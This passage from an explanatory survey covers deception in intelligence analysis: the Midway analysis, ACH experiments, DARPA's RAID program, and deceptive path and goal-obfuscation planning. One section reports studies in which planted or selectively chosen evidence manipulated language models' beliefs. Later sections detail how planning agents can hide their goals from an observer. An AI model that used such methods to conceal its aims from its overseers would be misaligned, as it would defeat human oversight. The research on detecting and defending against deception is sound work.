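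Some of that evidence supported the plan. Japanese aircraft had seen two American carriers near the Solomon Islands in mid-May, and radio intercepts still placed them in the South Pacific until 3 June. But nobody saw them there after 17 May, and they had no apparent objective in the area. American units occupied the reef where Japanese submarines were to refuel seaplanes for a flight over Pearl Harbor. Midway's defenders destroyed every long-range reconnaissance aircraft that approached. At the end of May, American patrols from the island began flying out to 700 miles instead of 500, and urgent radio traffic rose sharply in Hawaiian waters.

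Counting the evidence against each hypothesis gives different results in the two matrices. In the ACH matrix of 18 items, 9 count against the first hypothesis, 6 against the second and 7 against the ambush, so Heuer's rule would favour the second, that the American fleet stayed away. In the ACH-CD matrix, the counts are 9, 8 and 7, which narrowly favours the ambush.

The Bayesian network gives a much stronger result. Stech and Elsässer chose starting probabilities that reflected Japanese confidence, and then entered the evidence in the order in which it arrived:

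| Hypothesis | Starting probability | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, and sends carriers to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Surprised, and does not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Carriers waiting in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The signs of hiding and faking alone raised the probability of an ambush from 9 to over 85 per cent.

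Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle ended when they chose the evidence and the probabilities, so their analysis is a reconstruction with hindsight, not a test of their method. The starting probabilities matter less than the likelihoods. Raising the probability of an ambush from 9 to 98 per cent requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 500, which would raise even a starting probability of 1 per cent to about 83. Seventeen independent items of evidence would produce that ratio if each were only 1.44 times as probable with an ambush as without one. A slight bias in every estimate could therefore create near-certainty, and anyone who knows the outcome would find such a bias hard to avoid.

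The matrices also include a report by a Japanese scout who found the American carriers on the morning of the battle. Without it, the ambush and absent-fleet hypotheses tie in the ACH-CD matrix, with 7 items of evidence against each. The network reaches 98 per cent by 3 June, the day before the battle, so its result does not depend on that sighting.

The list of deception indicators is also worryingly flexible. It treats the failure to detect carriers around Hawaii as a sign of concealment, and radio traffic there in early June as a sign of a "double play", in which a deceiver reveals the truth in a suspicious way so that the enemy rejects it. Both readings are possible, but analysts who can interpret either the absence or the presence of signals as deception will find it everywhere. Estimating how probable each item is with and without deception limits this somewhat, because if an observation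 makes deception more likely, its absence must make deception less likely. Stech and Elsässer report no cases without an ambush, so it is unknown how often the network would have wrongly predicted one.

Better analysis might not have saved the Japanese carriers. On 2 June the Japanese Naval Staff concluded that the Americans had discovered the plan and might be sending carriers to ambush the fleet. The warning never reached the carriers, and their own estimate the next day was that no powerful enemy force was nearby.

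Stech and Elsässer suggest that a Japanese feint towards New Guinea or Australia in late May might have exposed the radio deception, because carriers actually in the area would probably have responded. But if the Americans had known that Japanese analysts were weighing the lack of sightings, they might have let a scout see something that looked like a carrier.

### Experiments with intelligence analysts

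Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the technique (ACH) a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Controlled experiments have not supported this. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation to two groups. One group received half a day of training in ACH and was told to use it, and the other worked without any set technique.

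The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population, and the analysts knew how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that the captive belonged to the second-largest tribe and a 31 per cent chance for the largest.

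| | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well evidence separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be assessed |

ACH made no significant difference to accuracy, though the groups were small enough that a moderate benefit could easily have been missed. The second row supports Stech and Elsässer's complaint about base rates. Training drew analysts' attention to how useful each item of evidence was, but only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's rule of relying solely on evidence against a hypothesis. Most added up the evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did.

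The experiment did not involve deception. The captive had taken a fictional truth serum, and the analysts knew that all his information was accurate. They were also given all the hypotheses, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of a possibility they would otherwise miss. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with neat, reliable data is unlikely to do better with messy or misleading data. This is a reasonable presumption, but a method meant to make people consider deception still needs to be tested on evidence that is partly deceptive.

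Earlier experiments were smaller. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced the tendency to favour an initial belief only among those without analytic experience. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found six experiments in all and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, although some parts may be useful.

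Defenders of ACH can point to a comparison made in 2000 by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Heuer argued in 2007 that ACH is especially useful for groups, because it shows colleagues where they disagree and makes the argument less personal. The evidence for this is thin. Nine groups of three students used a collaborative version and all still favoured their initial beliefs, but no group worked without ACH for comparison. Another defence is that ACH leaves a record that others can check, which is valuable even if accuracy doesn't improve. That defence is weaker because the trained analysts' conclusions didn't match their working.

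ACH-CD has had no comparable trial. It requires analysts to state probabilities explicitly, which addresses the neglect of base rates but also gives them many more numbers to estimate. An opponent has an interest in making those estimates wrong.

### Language models as analysts

Language models can fill in large matrices without tiring, but recent experiments have tested structured techniques and deceptive evidence separately. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on incomplete evidence from 988 cases, including accident investigations and computer failures. The models proposed hypotheses either directly or with a choice of 12 analytic techniques, including ACH. Their unaided ratings spanned more than 360 points. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, and stronger models did not benefit consistently more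 or less than weaker ones. The techniques sometimes did harm by narrowing the range of hypotheses, which ACH is meant to widen. The results don't isolate the effect of ACH, and nobody had planted false evidence in the cases.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, planted false evidence. One model drafted support for a false claim, a second looked for weaknesses and a third rewrote the text to remove them. Seven models then rated their belief in such claims from 1 to 5. The fabricated evidence raised their ratings by an average of 93 per cent, and GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. A warning from another model about the intent behind the evidence lowered belief by 8 to 41 per cent on average, depending on the models involved. These ratings are for false claims only. If the same warnings lowered belief in true claims, they would make the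 models more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false.

Even a purely local deception can work. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that one false article at the top of the search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, although the model could search thousands of truthful sources without limit. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, but even a model that checked individual facts perfectly could still be deceived. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), selected truthful posts led models to accept false rumours. To detect this kind of deception, a model would also need evidence of how the sender chose what to show.

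Evron (2026), in *Adversary Brains*, proposes using language models to run ACH continuously over thousands of hypotheses about computer intruders, though Heuer thought more than seven might be unmanageable by hand. The design gives more weight to evidence that is rare in a network's ordinary traffic, which is close to the correction Stech and Elsässer wanted. It treats each hypothesis taken from a published report as unconfirmed, because an intruder may have planted misleading details there. Unlike ACH-CD, it never counts the absence of evidence against a hypothesis, since the sensors may have missed something. This rule avoids many errors, but a Japanese analyst following it would have ignored the lack of carrier sightings in the South Pacific. Evron has not yet measured how many intruders the system detects or how many false alarms it raises.

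## The RAID program's search for feints and hidden forces

Stech and Elsässer analysed a battle whose outcome they already knew. Looking for deception is harder during a battle, against opponents who can invent new tricks as they go. In the autumn of 2004, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), a project to automate this search. DARPA wanted software that could tell a company commander in a city, within minutes, where the enemy was, what it would do next and which of its moves were deceptive. In US military usage, Blue is the commander's own side and Red is the enemy.

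### The two modules

RAID's Adversarial Reasoning Module predicted Red's actions and recommended moves for Blue. Its Deception Reasoning Module estimated what Red was hiding or faking and gave the first module the likely positions of unseen units.

*Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) lists the inputs to the deception module, which include what Red knows about Blue, what Red thinks Blue's sensors can detect, Red's usual tricks, its ability to use civilians as cover, what Red would have to give up to carry out a deception, and what it would gain if the deception worked. The module was designed to produce several alternative estimates, each with a likelihood, its assumptions and links to the evidence. It also alerted the commander to feints, decoys and possible ambushes.

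To estimate how often an enemy would fake a given piece of evidence, it helps to compare the resources the fake would require with what the enemy could gain. A feint that ties up six teams to distract one Blue platoon is less likely than a feint by one team that could leave the objective unguarded. In their research agenda, Kott and Ownby suggest looking for the hypothesis that would help the enemy most if Blue accepted it. They also warn that if software is trained to recognise Red's habits, Red can deceive Blue by displaying a familiar habit on purpose.

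### Weighing probability against danger

The deception module's main technique came from control theory. An ordinary Bayesian filter alternates between predicting how the situation will change, using a model of how each side moves, and revising the probabilities by Bayes' rule when an observation arrives. A simple planner then acts as if the most probable state were certain. McEneaney and Singh (2007), in *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making*, keep both filtering steps but change how the planner chooses the state to act on.

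Suppose Red's main force is either east or west of a building that Blue must protect, and Blue has one platoon to send. The two states are equally likely at first. Blue then gets a report of vehicles in the east, which has an 80 per cent chance of arriving if the main force is there and a 20 per cent chance if it is in the west. The probability of east rises to 80 per cent. Blue's losses depend on where it sends the platoon:

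| | Red's main force is east | Red's main force is west |
|---|---|---|
| Blue defends the east | 5 | 20 |
| Blue defends the west | 7 | 10 |

The simple planner defends the east, with an average loss of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. Defending the west would reduce the average loss to 7.6, because a wrong guess does less damage there.

The risk-sensitive method gives each state a score and acts on the state with the highest one:

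score = log(probability of the state) + κ × (expected loss in that state)

The expected loss is what Blue would lose if it knew the state and both sides played well from then on, which here is 5 for east and 10 for west. The number κ (kappa) sets how cautious Blue is:

| κ | Score for east | Score for west | Blue defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | East |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.39 | East |
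| 0.5 | 2.28 | 3.39 | West |

When κ is 0, the method is the same as the simple planner's. As κ grows, Blue gives more weight to the dangerous state, and eventually it assumes the worst whatever it observes. In this example Blue switches to the west when κ passes about 0.28.

Caution helps more if Red uses decoys. Suppose a Red force in the west would produce a report of vehicles in the east 60 per cent of the time, instead of 20. After such a report, the true probability that Red is in the east is only 57 per cent. The average loss is 11.4 from defending the east and 8.3 from defending the west. A planner who knew the decoy rate could see that the west is the better choice by averaging the losses, but the risk-sensitive planner with κ at 0.5 defends the west without knowing the rate.

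However, the danger of a state is only a rough substitute for the harm of misjudging it. The score uses only the losses of 5 and 10, which Blue suffers when it knows the state, and ignores the losses of 20 and 7, which it suffers when it guesses wrong. If Blue lost 15 instead of 7 by defending the west against an eastern attack, the scores would not change, and Blue would still defend the west. Its average loss would then be 14 if the report was as reliable as Blue first assumed, compared with 8 for defending the east.

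A reasoning opponent could also exploit a fixed κ. At κ = 0.5, Blue defends the west until the odds in favour of an eastern attack exceed about 12:1, so a Red commander who knows this can attack from the east while revealing less evidence than that.

McEneaney and Singh's other method, which they call deception-robust, accounts for deception explicitly. Blue considers the sequences of decoys and stealthy moves that Red could have made, and works out what it would now believe if it had known about each one. This gives a set of possible beliefs instead of a single one. Blue then chooses the action with the best worst case over the set, allowing for the penalty each sequence would have carried for Red. It assumes that Red knows both the true state and Blue's beliefs. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If Red has four choices at each step, ten steps give about a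 million sequences. The method also relies on a mathematical assumption that is hard to check for a particular problem.

McEneaney and Singh compared the methods in a small game. Red tries to get at least one real ground unit to a Blue asset by either of two routes, and can use decoys on one and stealth on the other. Blue has two armed drones, which need at least two time steps to change routes. Blue loses 20 points if Red reaches the asset and one point for each surviving Red unit. Over 8,000 runs at each setting, the risk-sensitive method did best with κ between 0.5 and 0.6, and at high values it did worse than the simple planner. The deception-robust method did better than both. The best κ depends on the problem, so a commander would have to find it before the battle, probably by practising against an opponent who might deceive differently from the real one.

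### Solving the game from the enemy's side

RAID predicted Red's movements with Linguistic Geometry, a method the computer scientist Boris Stilman had been developing since 1972. The battles were far too complex to search move by move. DARPA put the number of possibilities in the 2005 games at about 10^10,700, compared with about 10^32 for chess. Linguistic Geometry starts with a unit and a goal and builds sequences of moves that lead to that goal. It then adds enemy moves that could block those sequences, and the replies to those moves. It groups these sequences into clusters, does the same for other units and goals, and searches among the clusters.

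The program keeps a separate picture of what each side can see and, much as in a hypergame, solves the game for Red using Red's picture. If Blue hides a platoon, the program can predict what Red will do while unaware of it. For deception planning, Blue can then compare how Red would react to different displays and choose the most useful display. To discover deception by Red, the program reasons back from Red's moves, since a move that makes little sense for Red's apparent goal may make sense if Red has hidden units or a different goal. RAID's published scores for deception cover only discovery.

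### The games of 2005

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments in an Army combat simulator. Blue had 18 four-soldier teams and five armoured vehicles, and Red had 20 three-fighter teams. They fought for about two hours over a square kilometre of city, on missions such as defending four buildings. Five experienced wargamers played Red and could use any tactics.

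Each Blue commander played a scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The order varied. The Red players were not told which kind of opponent they faced, and in interviews afterwards they could not identify it. The commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations so that the scores would reflect its advice.

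| | With RAID | With the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, first experiment (nine pairs) | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Mean score, second experiment (nine pairs) | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| Feints identified, out of nine | 4 | 3 |

RAID had the higher score in 11 of the 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff were equally likely to win each pair, RAID would do at least that well about 24 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, RAID's average lead was 2.8 points, but it falls to 0.5 without two of the games. The results are good evidence that RAID was about as useful as the staff, but weak evidence that it was better. Matching four experienced people was still an achievement, especially as RAID took an average of two minutes to produce a prediction. RAID was clearly better at predicting movement, with about half the staff's average error in distance.

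The results on deception are much thinner. Ownby and Kott say that the difference between four feints and three is not statistically significant. Four hits in nine attempts is compatible with a true hit rate from about 14 to 79 per cent. Ownby and Kott also give no count of false alarms. If RAID had raised one false feint alert in each of its 18 scored games, 18 of its 22 alerts would have been wrong, and a commander would have had good reason to ignore them.

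The games did not test the search for hidden forces, because both sides could see every unit, as in chess. Ownby and Kott simplified the games this way because the software was immature, which left the deception module with only feints to find. According to Kott and Ownby, the module had a separate "limited-cognition technique" for feints in which nothing is hidden. The nine feints therefore probably provide little evidence of how well risk-sensitive or deception-robust estimation works.

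Another part of RAID inferred the mood of each Red team from its behaviour. In the second experiment it generally identified the same demoralised teams as the staff, but 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game RAID identified a "cowardly" team on Blue's flank. The Blue commander advanced without reinforcing that flank, and the team never attacked. But the Red players were acting out emotions they had been assigned. A Red commander could have deceived Blue by ordering a team to act cowardly until the flank was exposed and then attack.

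### When Red could hide

In later experiments, Blue no longer had full information. It typically started a game knowing the positions of only 20 to 25 per cent of Red's forces, and after that it depended on what its soldiers and sensors could see. The deception module now maintained a set of hypotheses about Red's positions and strength, and evaluated each one by combining new observations with signs that Red was concealing or faking something. The module was still based on risk-sensitive control, but the developers replaced parts of the theory with heuristics to get answers in time.

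In *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, Kott and Milks (2016) drew a circle around every position where RAID or the staff thought Red was, enlarged the circles until they contained half of Red's actual positions, and took the radius as the error. Sixty per cent of RAID's estimates had an error of 76 metres or less, while 60 per cent of the staff's had an error of 115 metres or less. About 34 per cent of RAID's estimates were within 50 metres, compared with about 10 per cent of the staff's.

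This is the best evidence that RAID could locate forces it couldn't see, but it has some weaknesses as a measure of how well RAID discovered deception. The error depends only on the half of Red's force that is easiest to cover, so a well-hidden ambush by the other half would not affect it. The measure also does not penalise false positions, so an estimate that marked every building in the city would have very small circles. Timing may have favoured RAID too. The experimenters logged its estimated positions every minute, while the staff produced new estimates for the comparison about every 15 minutes, and a team on foot can easily move 100 metres in that time.

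Kott and Milks argue for judging such a program against human experts instead of against the truth alone. The error in any estimate depends partly on the deceiver's skill, so a program that does well against a clumsy enemy may fail against a skilful one. If experts receive the same information, a skilful deceiver should increase their error too, and the difference between their error and the program's should stay roughly constant.

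This comparison is fairer than a raw error, but a badly deceived program could still pass if the experts were badly deceived too. The experts may also have been easy to match. Kott's article *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy’s) Mind* (2008) quotes Joe Moore, a retired colonel who commanded the opposing force at the Army's National Training Center, as saying that Blue forces there could rarely predict the opposing force's positions or intent.

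The argument also assumes that Red's tricks work about equally well on people and on software. An enemy who studied RAID could look for tricks that fool only the software. Red's players could not do this in the experiments because they did not know when they were facing RAID. Keeping them uninformed made the comparison with the staff fair, but the results therefore apply to an inventive opponent who was not adapting to RAID.

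DARPA had planned to count both the Red actions that RAID missed and those it predicted that never happened. From the second phase on, its criteria compared RAID's error rate with that of human experts. Those criteria covered all of Red's actions, not only deceptions. Kott and Milks report errors in location, but not how many decoys or feints RAID caught or how many it reported by mistake.

### From DARPA to the Army

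In August 2007, soldiers used RAID in a live exercise at Fort Dix, New Jersey. A company commander and his subordinates consulted it from a command vehicle while it read reports from FBCB2, the Army's battlefield command network. Kott's article mentions encouraging feedback from the soldiers but gives no accuracy figures for the exercise. That November, Stilman's company won a two-year Army contract to connect the technology to FBCB2, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Stilman to apply DARPA RAID technology to Army FBCB2 battle-management program* (2007). DARPA's project ended in 2008.

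After the RAID program, Linguistic Geometry continued in a successor called LG-RAID, which mainly helped commanders plan missions and compare courses of action. *Embedded Simulation to Prevent Tactical Surprise and Improve Soldier Performance* (Stevens, Eifert and colleagues, 2015) describes a later exercise at Fort Dix with four missions over five days. LG-RAID estimated where the enemy was likely to be, and a handheld device warned squad leaders when any of their soldiers came near one of those places. The software ran without crashing, but soldiers sometimes lost its guidance when they moved deep into the woods and out of radio contact with the commander's vehicle. These technical results show that warnings could reach a squad, but not whether the enemy was where LG-RAID predicted. If Red could work out where LG-RAID expected an ambush, it could set one somewhere else, and the squad would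 get no warning and wrongly feel safe.

The Army Research Laboratory later built a new test-bed, ARL Battlespace, partly because it considered existing AI inadequate for war games with uncertainty and deception. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a chess-like game with a land board and an air board, in which each unit sees only one square around it. In one scenario, Blue's soldiers fire through the left gap in a wall so that the enemy will expect an attack there, while Blue's tanks go through the right gap. In another, a cyberattack adds fake tanks to what the enemy sees.

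These scenarios were proposals that the pilot experiment did not test. In the pilot, five people played 20 games in pairs against opponents who chose their moves at random. A program then chose each action as often as the people had in the same kind of situation. In 1,000 games of each type, it beat random opponents 89 per cent of the time at capturing flags and 82 per cent at destroying enemy units. A random opponent has no beliefs to manipulate and no plan to conceal, so these results do not measure the ability to plan or discover deception.

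More recent theory models an opponent who knows that it is being tested. In *Integrating Sequential Hypothesis Testing into Adversarial Games* (2025), a Blue team tries to mislead Red's sequential test while carrying out its main task. The test adds up evidence as it arrives and stops when there is enough to decide between two hypotheses. Blue's objective includes the test's running result, so Blue can work out how much of its main task to sacrifice to mislead the test. Red moves first and has to allow for Blue's response when it chooses its strategy. The model lets the opponent adapt to the detector, which the design of the RAID experiments ruled out, but because it is purely mathematical it does not provide the count of hits and false alarms that those experiments lacked.

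## Planning a route that hides its destination

RAID had to look for deception in battles too complex to search move by move. Masters and Sardina studied a much smaller problem, with one traveller, one map and one observer who sees every step. This let them calculate exactly how close a traveller can get to its destination before the observer works out where it is going.

### The observer's formula

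Early goal recognition programs compared an agent's actions with a library of known plans. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) traces the main alternative, which uses ordinary planning software, to work by Ramirez and Geffner in 2009 and 2010. For each possible goal, their 2010 method finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that omits at least one of them. The less the observed actions add to the cost of reaching a goal, the more probable that goal is.

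For routes on a map, Masters and Sardina found that their observer's simpler formula ranks the goals almost identically. A goal's "cost difference" is the lowest cost of reaching it from the current position minus the lowest cost from the start, and the goal with the lowest cost difference is the most probable. Suppose a convoy starts 10 km from one town and 12 km from another. If it is now 6 km from the first and 7 km from the second, the cost differences are −4 and −5. The observer favours the second town, although the first is nearer, because the convoy has come 5 km closer to the second and only 4 km closer to the first.

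The formula depends only on the convoy's position, not on the route it took. A convoy that has circled a decoy town twice looks the same to this observer as one that has just arrived there. If she starts out thinking all the goals are equally likely, a single heat map can therefore show her beliefs for every route.

### How close a route can get

A step is truthful if the observer considers the real goal more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. Every route starts with a tie and ends at the real goal, which the observer can identify by then. Each route therefore has a last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful.

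Masters and Sardina measure a route's deceptiveness in three ways:

- Magnitude is how deceptive each step is. For simulation, it is the probability of the leading false goal minus that of the real one. For dissimulation, it is the entropy of the observer's beliefs, which is highest when she considers all the goals equally likely.
- Density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps.
- Extent is how far the traveller gets before its last deceptive point.

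Masters and Sardina measure extent by path completion, which is the lowest cost from the start to the goal minus the lowest cost from the current position to the goal. This is the observer's cost difference with the sign reversed. Loops and detours add nothing to path completion, whereas they would inflate a count of steps. Suppose one route has its last deceptive point at step 312, with 200 steps still to go, and another has it at step 203, with 10 to go. The first route deceives the observer for longer, but the second is much closer to the goal at its last deceptive point, so counting steps would be a poor measure.

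The map limits how far any route can deceive. Let a be the cheapest cost from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to a false goal, and c the cost between the two goals. A point on the cheapest path between the goals, at a cost of x from the real one, is c − x from the false one. The observer considers the goals equally likely where

x − a = (c − x) − b

which gives x = (c + a − b) / 2.

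If a is 10 km, b is 12 km and c is 8 km, then x is 3 km. At the point 3 km from the real goal and 5 km from the false one, the cost differences are 3 − 10 = −7 and 5 − 12 = −7, so the goals tie. Anywhere closer to the real goal is more than 5 km from the false one, so the observer favours the real goal for at least the last 3 km, however long a detour the traveller takes.

If there are several false goals, the planner calculates x for each and uses the one with the smallest value. The best decoys are close to the real goal but further from the start. If the shortest road to the decoy passes through the real goal, x is zero and the traveller can take the direct route without revealing its destination. If the decoy is on the way to the real goal, the traveller reveals its destination as soon as it passes the decoy. On a grid, there may be no square exactly at the tie point, so the last deceptive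 point may be slightly further from the real goal than the formula indicates.

### Four strategies

Masters and Sardina propose four ways to plan a route that stays deceptive up to this limit. These methods work as follows on open ground, where the shortest path is a straight line, for the same two goals and a direct route of 10 km.

1. Go to the decoy first and then to the real goal. This takes 20 km, and the observer favours the decoy until the traveller is 3 km from the real goal.
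2. Go straight to the tie point and then to the real goal. This takes only 13.07 km, but the real goal is ahead for most of the way. Halfway to the tie point, the cost differences are about −4.6 for the real goal and −4.3 for the decoy.
3. Aim for the tie point, but make the search penalise places that are closer to the real goal than to the decoy. This pushes the route towards the decoy where there is a choice.
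4. Remove every truthful place from the map and find the shortest route to the tie point through the rest. Here the route follows the curve along which the two goals tie, and is only about 20 metres longer than the second one.

The first strategy mainly simulates, while the fourth dissimulates in this example because the observer considers the two goals equally likely until the traveller is 3 km away.

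Masters and Sardina tested the strategies on 50 problems from two video-game maps, adding three false goals at random to each problem. They cut off each route at the distance from the goal where deception becomes impossible, and used Ramirez and Geffner's method to calculate the observer's beliefs at six points along the remaining part.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
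|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | 78% | 68% | 40% | 32% | 22% | 12% |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the tie point | 245.2 | 92% | 88% | 76% | 72% | 62% | 74% |
| Tie point with penalty | 245.6 | 90% | 90% | 72% | 66% | 68% | 70% |
| Truthful places removed | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both strategies guarantee perfect scores against the observer that the planner assumes, so those scores are not surprising. The route lengths are more useful. Full deception with the fourth strategy added 15 per cent to the shortest route, compared with 74 per cent for going to the decoy first. The two shorter alternatives saved little more than 1 per cent over the fourth strategy and often revealed the destination early.

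The fourth strategy took about 6,800 times as long to compute as the shortest route, because the program worked out whether each place was deceptive during the search. Masters and Sardina suggest calculating the heat map in advance, so that the search only has to look up each place. They did not time this version, but it should be fast because the simplified formula needs only distances, and a single sweep outwards from each goal gives its distance to every place on the map.

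Masters and Sardina think it reasonable to assume a naive observer for a first encounter, but they expect an observer who sees the traveller repeatedly to adapt.

### Deceiving within a distance limit

In *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) object that the 2017 method uses only one false goal at a time and does not let the traveller set a distance limit. Their planner scores every place for simulation, dissimulation or a mixture of the two, based on the observer's beliefs about all the goals. It then looks for the route with the highest total score within the distance limit.

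On an 11-by-11 grid, their simulation and mixed routes were deceptive at all five points tested. Masters and Sardina's fourth strategy was also deceptive at all five, and its route was just as short and took less than half the time to compute. The dissimulation route began with a loop and revealed the destination in its last two-fifths. The newer planner did no better at keeping the real goal from looking the most likely, so its advantage is control over the route's length and the kind of deception.

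That control requires much more computation. On large maps, scoring every place took an average of two and a half hours, and planning a simulation route took another 43 seconds. Xu and colleagues reduced these times by planning on a shrunken copy of the map and using the result to guide a search on a simplified version of the original. Merging each two-by-two block of squares cut the scoring time to about 19 minutes and the planning time to 10 seconds. The share of simulation routes that were still deceptive at the last point tested fell only from 86 to 80 per cent. With eight-by-eight blocks, scoring took 3 seconds, but that share fell to 52 per cent.

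### From routes to other plans

A plan to deliver packages or stack blocks also has a goal that an observer may want to infer. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) adapts deceptive routes to such problems with two ideas from automated planning. A landmark is something that every successful plan for a goal must achieve at some point, such as picking up the only key to a locked room. A centroid is a state with the lowest average distance to the possible goals. A related concept, the minimum covering state, minimizes the distance to the farthest goal. A planner can mislead an observer by achieving landmarks that belong to a false goal, or confuse her by heading for a state between the goals.

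Price and colleagues also define deception more strictly than Masters and Sardina do. They count an action as truthful if it could be the first step of an optimal plan for the real goal from the current state. A driver whose road is on the shortest route to several towns, including the real destination, is therefore truthful, although Masters and Sardina would call the same steps deceptive. This definition does not depend on how the observer reasons, so the planner does not have to guess that, but it also does not measure whether the observer is actually deceived.

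The score for a plan is the share of its actions that are deceptive, divided by the share of its cost that is extra. When every action costs 1, this is the number of deceptive actions divided by the extra cost. In one example, a robot needs four keys to reach its goal, and the shortest plan takes 24 actions. If the robot first goes to a false goal that needs three of the same keys, the plan takes 48 actions, of which 14 are deceptive, and scores 14/24 = 0.58. If it just collects the three shared keys first, the plan takes 30 actions, of which 4 are deceptive, and scores 4/6 = 0.67. The second plan scores higher although it contains far less deception, so the score measures deception per unit of extra cost and not how well the plan hides the goal.

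The authors therefore also tested their plans on two goal recognition programs, one of which uses landmarks itself. They used ten problems in each of three domains, with three possible goals in each problem. These are some of the results for logistics, where trucks and aircraft deliver packages:

| Plan | Average cost | Real goal not ranked first, basic program | Real goal not ranked first, program with landmarks |
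|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 13.7 | 44% of the plan | 40% |
| Nearest false goal first | 21.3 | 90% | 91% |
| False goal with most shared landmarks first | 22.3 | 90% | 91% |
| Covering state between the real goal and the goal nearest the start | 16.0 | 69% | 54% |

Going to a false goal first was again the most reliable way to deceive, but it again greatly increased the plan's cost, by 55 per cent or more. The covering state was a compromise that added only 17 per cent, though finding it took about a minute instead of a few seconds. When landmarks were added to the recognition program in grid navigation, the share of the honest, lowest-cost plan during which the program failed to rank the real goal first fell from 72 to 31 per cent. For plans that went to the nearest false goal first, the share fell only from 92 to 83 per cent.

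### Plans that fit several goals

A planner can also hide its goal when the observer doesn't see every action. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, assume that different actions can produce the same observation. After each observation, the observer lists every state the world could be in. Goal obfuscation uses a "k-ambiguous" plan, which achieves the real goal and leaves states on the observer's final list that satisfy at least k of the possible goals.

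In one example, a robot has to put block A on block B, and the observer can detect only that the robot has picked up, put down, stacked or unstacked something. The shortest plan takes six actions. To keep three goals possible from the observer's point of view, the robot continues for another six, including picking up blocks and putting them straight back down. In another demonstration, a real robot asks a person to stir, then picks up an unlabelled container of sugar while the person is distracted. The person knows the robot has added an ingredient, but not whether it was sugar or salt.

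The planner searches for a sequence of actions that brings the robot closer to its real goal and the observer's list closer to including the decoy goals. In the worst case, its memory use grows exponentially with the size of the problem. On small test problems with five goals to keep possible, the planner took an average of 32 to 56 seconds, depending on the domain.

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) adds an ally who needs to understand the plan. In one example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B. The ally can tell which factory a package came from, but the adversary can't. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the ally still has four possible pairs to consider. If it takes both from A, the ally knows which pair it has, while the adversary still has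 six possibilities. The paper proves that if at least k equally probable goals remain possible, a rational adversary can identify the real one with probability at most 1/k.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because goals that all fit the observations need not be equally probable. An adversary who knew that the truck tries to help its ally would expect both packages to come from the same factory. That would leave two possible pairs instead of six, giving the adversary a one in two chance of guessing right.

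The 2018 paper acknowledges a version of this problem. Its planner is deterministic, so an observer with a copy could run it for each possible goal and see which one produces the observed sequence. The paper suggests adding random noise to the search but does not test this. Noise would make the observer less certain, but she could still run her copy many times for each goal and learn which one produces that sequence most often.

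Masters and Sardina's fourth strategy has the same weakness. In the example with goals 10 and 12 km away, a traveller bound for the nearer goal follows a slightly curved path to the tie point. One bound for the further goal aims for the same point, but its shortest deceptive route is a straight line. The two routes are never more than a few hundred metres apart, but an observer who knew the strategy and could see the bend would know the destination long before the traveller reached the tie point.

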